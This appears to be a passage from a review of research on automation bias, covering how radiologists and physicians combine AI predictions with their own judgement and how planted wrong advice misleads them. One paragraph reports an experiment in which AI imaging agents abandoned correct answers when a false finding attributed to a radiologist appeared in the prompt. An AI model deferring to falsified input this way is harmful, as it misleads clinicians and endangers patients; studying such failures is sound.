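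The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on more than 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the X-ray alone. The main analysis covers two of them: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Most such conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists assessed every patient, and the researchers treated a condition as present if the radiologists' average probability estimate was above 50%.

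To see how advice changes a judgement, researchers need the same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI, but the radiologist may remember the earlier reading. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by running three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition, so they never saw an X-ray twice.
- 33 radiologists read every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
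- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The results were similar in all three.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The AI reached 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88.

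Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although it did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. The general practitioners in Pálfi and colleagues' study moved much further, about halfway towards a risk calculator's estimate, though the two measures are not quite the same. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard.

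Dislike of the AI doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It made radiologists less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability, and when they had already been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition.

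### Two mistakes in combining readings

To explain these losses, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own judgement. Their method uses odds, the chance that a patient has a condition divided by the chance that the patient does not. It also uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it.

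Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees an X-ray pattern with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI then makes a prediction that also has a likelihood ratio of 4.

If the AI's reading is independent of the radiologist's, the odds rise again to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI's reading is based only on the pattern that the radiologist already noticed, it adds nothing and the chance is still 31%. A radiologist who goes to 64% in this situation has counted the same evidence twice. Dependence neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, means treating one's own reading and the AI's as independent evidence when both rest on the same data. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because a radiologist's and an AI's readings of the same X-ray will be based on some of the same features.

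The radiologist can also give the AI the wrong weight. The researchers described this with an equation in logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The weights b and d are both 1 for someone who combines the evidence perfectly, provided that the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In this model, b is smaller than d under automation neglect, which means giving an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal and colleagues call the opposite case, where b is larger than d, automation bias. Their definition is narrower than the usual one, because a radiologist can give the AI too much weight and still check its output carefully.

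In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists made both mistakes. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, and they gave it a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would reach odds of 4^0.26 × (4/9)^0.88 = 0.70, which is a 41% chance.

That answer is too high if the AI has only repeated what the radiologist saw, and too low if its reading is independent. The 41% could therefore be over-reliance or under-reliance, and we can't tell which without knowing how much the two readings overlap. Any measure of how far a clinician moves towards the advice, including the weight of advice, has this problem.

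Neither mistake was among the eight biases used to make predictions in the previous section. Automation neglect resembles overconfidence, since both involve giving one's own judgement too much weight. Dependence neglect has a closer match in Elmore and Feinstein's study of patients' histories, where a radiologist could count an alarming history twice.

The evidence for dependence neglect is indirect. Nobody asked the radiologists whether they thought the AI's reading was independent of their own, and the instructions had told them that the AI used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the mistake from how well three versions of the equation fitted the data, an analysis they had not preregistered. They also had to estimate the correct combination of the two readings with another machine-learning model, because nobody can observe what a radiologist sees in an X-ray.

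### How an accurate AI can make radiologists worse

Automation neglect can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. If the advice changes that radiologist's decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner would have made. The radiologist misses some possible improvements but doesn't get worse.

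Dependence neglect can make the radiologist adjust an estimate too far or even in the wrong direction. Suppose that the base rate is 10%, the radiologist's own estimate is 60% and the AI gives 30%. Alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the base rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence should therefore raise the estimate above 60%. But the AI has assessed the same suspicious X-ray. If it usually gives much higher figures for X-rays that look this bad to a radiologist, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

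Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by the effect dependence neglect would have in each case, then looked at how the AI had changed the radiologists' errors. An error is the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the right answer, which is 0% or 100%.

| What dependence neglect would do | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
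| Move the radiologist the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Move the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

As the theory predicts, the AI helped where it had to help and did harm where it could only do harm. Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which matches the average effect of about zero.

It is still hard to picture a radiologist who puts the chance at 60%, sees the AI's 30% and raises the estimate. Many people would probably move part of the way towards the AI's number, which could cause some of the same damage. If a radiologist correctly puts the chance of an opacity at 5% and moves towards an uncertain 40%, the estimate becomes less accurate, even if the radiologist has no view on whether the two readings are independent.

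Theorists have since studied the consequences of double-counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that showing people an informative AI prediction can make their decisions worse if they misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people who count evidence twice can do better by trusting the AI less than is warranted, because this reduces the error from double-counting. If that is right, radiologists' automation neglect partly offsets their double-counting, and correcting only the neglect could make their decisions worse. In the first example, giving the AI's prediction full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate from 41% to 66%, even in the case where the right answer is 31%.

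The AI did improve the accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Their experience and their accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an accurate view of one's own ability is one characteristic that does, which fits the prediction that overconfident clinicians will use AI advice worst. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined this characteristic in radiologists.

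### Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better not to show them the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would be best for each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. They did not know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

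For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, a division of work that hospitals could adopt as policy. This result depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

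The calculation treats each condition separately, although a real X-ray can show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases the AI passes to them as they read cases in the experiment. They might not, because a radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases will expect the rest to be difficult.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 125 clinicians making treatment decisions saw an AI's inaccurate predictions, while for another 134 the system withheld them. Withholding the inaccurate predictions brought false positives back to the level of clinicians working alone, but false negatives remained higher. The increase in false negatives appeared only in clinicians who were new to AI. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A clinician working with an AI that sometimes withholds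 its prediction may therefore behave differently from one who has no AI, but Agarwal and colleagues' calculation treats the two as the same.

### Advice in words instead of numbers

CheXpert gave a probability, but many systems give only a category or an alert. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), studied how people respond to this kind of advice when they don't know how the system produced it. Their 377 participants were members of the American public, not clinicians. For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21. An AI then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

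The AI was right for 76% of the photographs. The participants were right for 62% before getting its advice and 66% after, so most of them would have done better to copy the AI. They kept their original estimate in 79% of cases, often because the advice agreed with it.

When the AI's advice contradicted them, the participants who had been surest changed their estimates the most. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it from an average of 2.5% to 32%, while those who had put it at 40–50% raised it by only about 8 points.

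Bayes' theorem implies the opposite pattern. The AI answered "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If the AI's judgement is independent of the participant's, an "over 21" answer should raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, but an estimate of 45% to about 69%. By this standard, the participants overreacted when they had been nearly certain and underreacted when they had been unsure. The large changes may still have been sensible, since people who are right 62% of the time should rarely be 97.5% sure of an answer.

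Kovach and colleagues first fitted an equation much like the one used for the radiologists. It gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.51 and the participant's own estimate a weight of 0.78, which again indicates automation neglect. But the equation accounted for only 42% of the predictable variation, while a much simpler rule accounted for 91%. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the advice agrees with it and move a little over halfway to 50% if the advice contradicts it. For example, a participant at 10% who hears "more likely over 21" would go to about 32%.

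This rule doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. Half of the participants learned how often the AI was right, both overall and for each age group, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. Individuals varied, however, and the equation described 38% of the participants better than a more flexible version of the simple rule did.

The study matters for radiologists because the estimates of 0.26 and 0.88 come from the type of equation that performed poorly in it. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence of the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was fairly confident, radiologists changed their opinion more if it contradicted a confident opinion than if they had been undecided. This would help to explain why the AI harmed the judgements of radiologists who had been confidently and correctly ruling a condition out. Automation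 neglect may describe radiologists fairly well on average but poorly predict how an individual radiologist will respond when the AI disagrees.

This pattern may not depend on the advice coming from an AI. Kovach and colleagues also looked at data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which lay people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Participants changed their minds in similar ways under either label.

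### Why the machine gets too much weight in one study and too little in another

Branch and colleagues' radiologists appear to have given the AI's prediction too much weight, while Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave it about a quarter of the weight they should have. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Branch and colleagues measured whether estimates of cancer were too high, which is different from trusting the AI too much. A radiologist who still suspects cancer after a perfect AI has ruled it out has too high an estimate but is giving the AI too little weight.

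The rest probably comes from what other information the radiologists had. In the study without images, the AI's prediction was the only information about the individual woman, and everything else was a statistic about groups of women or about the system. Radiologists who had an X-ray also formed their own impression and could weigh the AI's prediction against it. In both studies they gave the most weight to whatever seemed to tell them most directly about the patient, which was the AI's prediction in the study without images and their own reading in the study with X-rays. Radiologists who use an AI to detect bleeding in the brain describe themselves similarly in the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*. Half of the 65 respondents agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their interpretation, and only two agreed that they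 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

This would make over-reliance on a wrong suggestion most likely when clinicians have little evidence of their own, for example because the image is hard to read or the disease is outside their specialty. Under-reliance should be more common when they have a clear first impression.

The form of the advice also differed. To interpret a verdict of "positive", a clinician has to combine it with a base rate and two error rates, which the radiologists in the first study did badly. A probability such as CheXpert's already takes these into account. Branch and colleagues proposed that CAD systems display the chance of cancer for each mammogram. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that this would not be enough. Their radiologists received a probability and still failed to benefit, because they had to combine it with their own opinion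 of the same image without being shown how much the two overlapped.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because the two studies differ in many other ways and neither varied both the evidence and the form of the advice. Researchers could test the explanations directly by showing the same radiologists either a verdict or a probability, with or without the image, and comparing the results across the four conditions.

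Short experiments also can't show whether clinicians learn to use an AI better. Radiologists in a hospital may later find out which of the AI's alarms were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI deserved more weight than they had been giving it, or they may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

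## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer of an AI's findings over time, and it would help to know which findings were wrong. Some researchers introduce the errors themselves so that they know which advice is wrong. They take cases with an established answer, give clinicians right advice for some and wrong advice for others, and count how often the clinicians answer correctly in each group.

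The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. Suppose physicians would diagnose 80% of a set of cases correctly working alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice gives a loss of 20 percentage points. Comparing it with right advice gives a loss of 30, but 10 of those points are the missed benefit of right advice, and only 20 are harm from wrong advice. The best-known experiments mostly compare wrong advice with right advice.

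### A chatbot with errors in half its answers

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a group that could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 to a group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

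Nobody had to read the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of the participants in each group did.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians earned points for listing three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. The three physicians who graded the answers did not know which group had written them.

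| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses comes from the other three. On those, the second group's accuracy would have been about 29 points lower than the first group's, at roughly 62%. The physicians who never consulted ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

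We can't tell how much of the gap is harm, since no group worked without ChatGPT. We also can't learn much from the trial about the value of training because, as Sánchez points out in a review written after its publication, every participant had taken the course. The course did not prevent the errors, but it may have made them less common.

### Wrong grades on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues had found larger losses two years earlier, in the mammography experiment where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Sánchez, who is also the source for the results below, reports that the 27 radiologists first read ten other mammograms for which the suggested category was always right, so that they would trust the system.

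| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Wrong suggestions separated them, though even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points.

When the suggestion is right, a radiologist can only be wrong by rejecting it, so the middle column shows that all three groups rejected about one right suggestion in five. The same radiologists therefore over-relied on the system in some cases and under-relied on it in others.

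### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Software can also mislead a radiologist by flagging nothing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied this with readers who had just taken part in a British trial of CAD. The trial had found that CAD did not significantly change readers' average accuracy, but it included few cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving some of those films unmarked and marking only the wrong places on others.

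Twenty readers using CAD recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was lower than the researchers had expected, possibly because the cases were hard. They then had 19 other readers read the same films without CAD, and those readers recalled 68%.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
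| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

This comparison has a group without advice, but the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the first. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, so they may have been less willing to recall women in general. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers, it could also explain nine of the 25 points for unmarked cancers, leaving about 16 points to be explained by the missing marks.

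Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to detect on the films. The researchers concluded this from the answers of six experienced readers, who looked at the films again knowing where each cancer was. Without those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

A more recent experiment avoided mismatched groups by having the same ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI marks. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample is small, but the loss is at least as large as the one Alberdi and colleagues found.

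Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways this could happen. A reader who sees no marks might search the film less carefully and never notice the cancer. Or the reader might notice something ambiguous but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. The second is a misuse of CAD, which its makers designed to draw attention to suspicious areas, not to judge them. The eye-tracking experiment gives some support to the first, because readers' gaze changed only when the marks were wrong.

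### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

None of these experiments shows that clinicians follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. Wrong information from any source might have misled them as much. Zwaan, who earlier tested whether experts can recognise biases, has raised this objection with Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu.

If a physician treats a patient according to a wrong potassium result, we wouldn't call it laboratory bias, because laboratories are usually right, a physician can't repeat every test, and trusting them is sensible. To show a bias, researchers need evidence that clinicians trusted the source more than its record warranted, or that they stopped checking because the source was a machine. Under the registration of the trial in Pakistan, however, a larger gap in scores counts as stronger automation bias, so a physician who checked a wrong recommendation carefully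 and still found it convincing would count as biased.

There is plenty of evidence that wrong information misleads clinicians when no software is involved. In Elmore and Feinstein's study, false patient histories led an average of four in ten radiologists to change a diagnosis. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones.

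Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the objection most directly. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short history and a paragraph of advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was deliberately wrong for two of the eight cases. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both advisers as performing at expert level.

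The radiologists were about 40 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. The label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires about trust.

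So the best test of the objection does not refute it, but the test is less conclusive than it sounds. Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, and the estimate of the label's effect is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a roughly twofold change in the odds of a correct diagnosis.

The two advisers in the experiment also differed only in name, whereas real software and colleagues differ in when and how they give advice. Physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note, and can discuss it with them. Software may give its advice first, on every case, and without discussion. These differences could increase over-reliance on software even if physicians trust it no more than they trust colleagues. Even if physicians respond to bad advice from both in the same way, the adviser that gives it more often will do more damage.

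### A control group that would settle the question

Researchers need at least three randomly assigned groups to separate the ordinary effect of wrong information from any effect specific to AI. One group would work alone, one would receive wrong advice from a colleague, and one would receive the same advice from an AI.

If the first group gets 80% of the cases right, the second 58% and the third 50%, wrong AI advice has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. A colleague's wrong advice would have lowered it by 22, so only the other 8 are due to the advice coming from AI. If the second and third groups scored the same, the objection would be correct for that task. Qazi and colleagues had neither of the first two groups, and Gaube and colleagues lacked only the first.

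Both groups that receive advice should also receive some correct advice. Clinicians who distrusted all software would follow wrong advice less often when it came from an AI than from a colleague, but they would not be better at telling whether the AI's advice was right.

The researchers must also separate the source of the advice from its format. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) ran into this problem in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, an experiment on AI agents (programs that use other tools to complete a task). The strongest agent abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the prompt contained a false finding attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when an image-analysis tool returned the same finding. The radiologist's finding always came as a sentence in the prompt, and the tool's always came as data that the agent had to request,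 so the difference could be due to the source or to the format.

These results are not evidence about clinicians, but an experiment with clinicians could easily make the same mistake by comparing a colleague's spoken opinion with an AI's coloured box on a screen. Roy and colleagues recommend crossing the two factors, so that each source delivers its advice in each format. For clinicians, this would mean testing written notes and marks on the image, each from a colleague and from an AI.

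The choice of remedy depends on whether the error is specific to machines. If physicians trust advice too much because it comes from software, teaching them how software fails should help. If they give too much weight to any confident suggestion, a course on AI may miss the cause, and it would make more sense to change when they see the suggestion or how easily they can check it.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

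Researchers plant far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Group without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | No |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 20 of 30 cancers missed | Yes, but not randomised |

Experiments plant many errors because testing one error in every hundred cases would require an enormous number of readings. But clinicians may not catch errors more reliably when a system is more accurate. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. Suppose software is wrong on 300 of 1,000 mammograms and radiologists follow half of the wrong suggestions. They make 150 mistakes. If better software is wrong on only 30 and radiologists follow 80% of those suggestions, they make 24. Patients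 are much safer with the better software, but radiologists catch a smaller share of its errors. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore exaggerate the total harm and underestimate how often clinicians follow a given wrong suggestion.

Some participants also had good reason to trust the software. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had just seen ten right suggestions in a row. A standard statistical rule of thumb would put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 12, or about 8%, but 30% of the suggestions in the following set were wrong. The readers with CAD had learned from the earlier trial that an unmarked film rarely contained a cancer. Each of that trial's sets of 60 cases had contained one or two unmarked cancers, and the new set contained nine. Nobody told them that the software would do worse. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four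 of those thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

This makes the results weaker evidence of irrational trust. They are still relevant to hospitals, where software can deteriorate unnoticed, for example when the mix of patients changes. The experiments resemble that situation more than they resemble the daily use of a stable system.

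However, early success may matter less than it seems. The review about Alzheimer's disease describes another experiment, in which the order of right and wrong suggested diagnoses did not affect how readily physicians accepted later ones.

Test sets contain too many cases of disease as well as too many errors. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study by Feinstein and Thomas Egglin, which found that radiologists' judgements about lung disease depended on how common the disease was among the cases they read. Because of this "context bias", readers' accuracy on a test set, with or without CAD, is not a good guide to their accuracy in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer. But the bias can't explain why readers did worse with CAD than without it, since both groups saw the same films.

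Experiments with written cases leave out most of a consultation. Cusacovich and colleagues note that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed texts or structured tasks, in which the physician does not have to decide what to ask the patient. A wrong suggestion early in a real consultation could keep the physician from asking the question that would expose it. But a physician with a real patient can repeat the examination or wait for a test result, and has more reason to be careful.

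GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the model's age matters more for how realistic the errors are than for how readily physicians follow them. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be subtler than the ones a researcher would invent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the errors, so the trial does not measure how much harm they did. It found that physicians scored 7.6 points higher if they also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation. They could apparently reject wrong advice when they knew which advice to doubt. But the rating came from three other language models, so some of these physicians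 may have been deferring to those models instead.

Pooled estimates of the harm are much smaller than the losses in the mammography experiment. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A clinician who would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time would then be wrong about 25% of the time, which is a believable increase for ordinary use. But the 26% figure is an average over very different systems and tasks, and Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies had reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

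### Who follows wrong advice

Experience seems to give clinicians some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice, and physicians with less training in reading X-rays accepted about 62%. This supports Norman's view that errors come from missing knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation if even radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice.

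Skilled readers may also have more to lose from using CAD. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and others in which CAD raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating mammography readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5. These findings are compatible with the protective effect of experience. A strong reader who relaxes because the software has marked nothing will miss a faint cancer that they would have found alone, but that a weak reader would have missed anyway.

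Gaube and colleagues called 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians "susceptible" because they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. But each of them had only two such cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both. The actual shares were 27.5% and 28.3%, so chance could produce nearly all of this pattern even if no radiologist was easier to mislead than another. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience and attitude to AI, significantly predicted susceptibility within either group.

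Clinicians may not notice when AI advice misleads them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) studied second-year medical students who had attended a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot. The students could not reliably tell whether the chatbot's influence was helpful or harmful.

### Which biases fit the results

The unmarked cancers are the most informative result, because they contradict several predictions. Base-rate neglect, the inverse error and regret should all make clinicians trust all-clears too little. Branch and colleagues' radiologists did overestimate the chance of cancer after a negative verdict, but they saw no image. Alberdi and colleagues' readers, who had the films, trusted the absence of marks too much, so these biases can't explain omission errors. Perhaps the readers did not think of an unmarked film as a verdict and simply found less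 to look at.

Anchoring fits Gaube and colleagues' experiment better than Alberdi and colleagues'. Gaube and colleagues' physicians saw a diagnosis before they had formed their own, and the researchers suggest that the physicians anchored on it and then looked for features that agreed with it. But Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to look at the films before CAD's output. If they did, anchoring should have kept them close to their own reading. Premature closure explains the missed cancers more easily, since a reader can form an impression first and still cut the search short when CAD marks nothing.

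Confirmation bias is just as hard to isolate. Gaube and colleagues presented each wrong diagnosis with plausible supporting findings, so physicians didn't have to look for support. A physician who accepted the diagnosis might have been biased, or might have weighed the findings fairly and been misled.

Regret received some direct support from a pilot study of radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* found that wrong AI results misled them less when they believed the hospital would delete the results than when they believed it would keep them in the patient's file. Deleting a result does not change how likely it is to be right, but it removes the evidence that the radiologist overruled the software, which would be embarrassing or worse if the software turned out to be right. The study therefore comes close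 to a proper test of regret, though this regret differs from the kind Feinstein described because it concerns blame more than harm to the patient.

Overconfidence should make clinicians rely too little on AI advice, but experiments that count only responses to wrong advice will not detect this. Radiologists in the mammography experiment rejected some correct suggestions, which is consistent with overconfidence. The results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, are also consistent with it. On difficult cases, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have been too sure of their first impressions to accept its correct suggestions, but the trial did not test this, and they may instead have asked it poor questions.

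Observer variability could account for some of the changes that look like deference. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the original British trial and found that readers made different decisions with and without CAD in about 28% of cases. They acknowledged that some of these differences could be random, and the trial had no group that read the films twice without CAD.

The list of biases omits how difficult the advice is to check. Researchers had usually thought that automation bias arises when people are juggling several tasks, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the software's answer was complicated to verify. Goddard and colleagues likewise list workload, complexity and time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the X-rays on which results differed greatly between right and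 wrong advice included two with abnormalities in well-known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. However, when Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of their prescribing scenarios and interrupted some of the students, neither made a difference.

Anchoring, premature closure and confirmation bias remain the hardest to tell apart. All three predict that clinicians who see a wrong answer first will often agree with it, and none of these experiments randomly varied whether the clinicians or the software answered first.

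## Experiments on order, anchoring and confidence

If clinicians anchor, their final answer should depend on whether they or the AI answered first. If they are overconfident, those whose confidence most exceeds their accuracy should reject good advice most often. Researchers have started to test both predictions and to measure how much an AI's number shifts a clinician's own estimate.

### Estimating tumour cells twice

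In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

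The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. By this standard, 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%) were negative consultations, in which an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed the AI to the right side. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it moved experts to the wrong side of 25% slightly more often than to the right side.

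The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where a negative consultation was impossible. A study of skin lesions shows how much the denominator matters. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 pictures before and after seeing an AI's rating. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 82 of 5,352 cases, or 1.5%. But they had been right and the AI wrong in only 569 cases, so they made this error in 14% of the cases where it was possible.

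The rate also depends on how good the AI is. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to drop a correct diagnosis in 1.5% of cases and to correct a wrong one in 4.1%.

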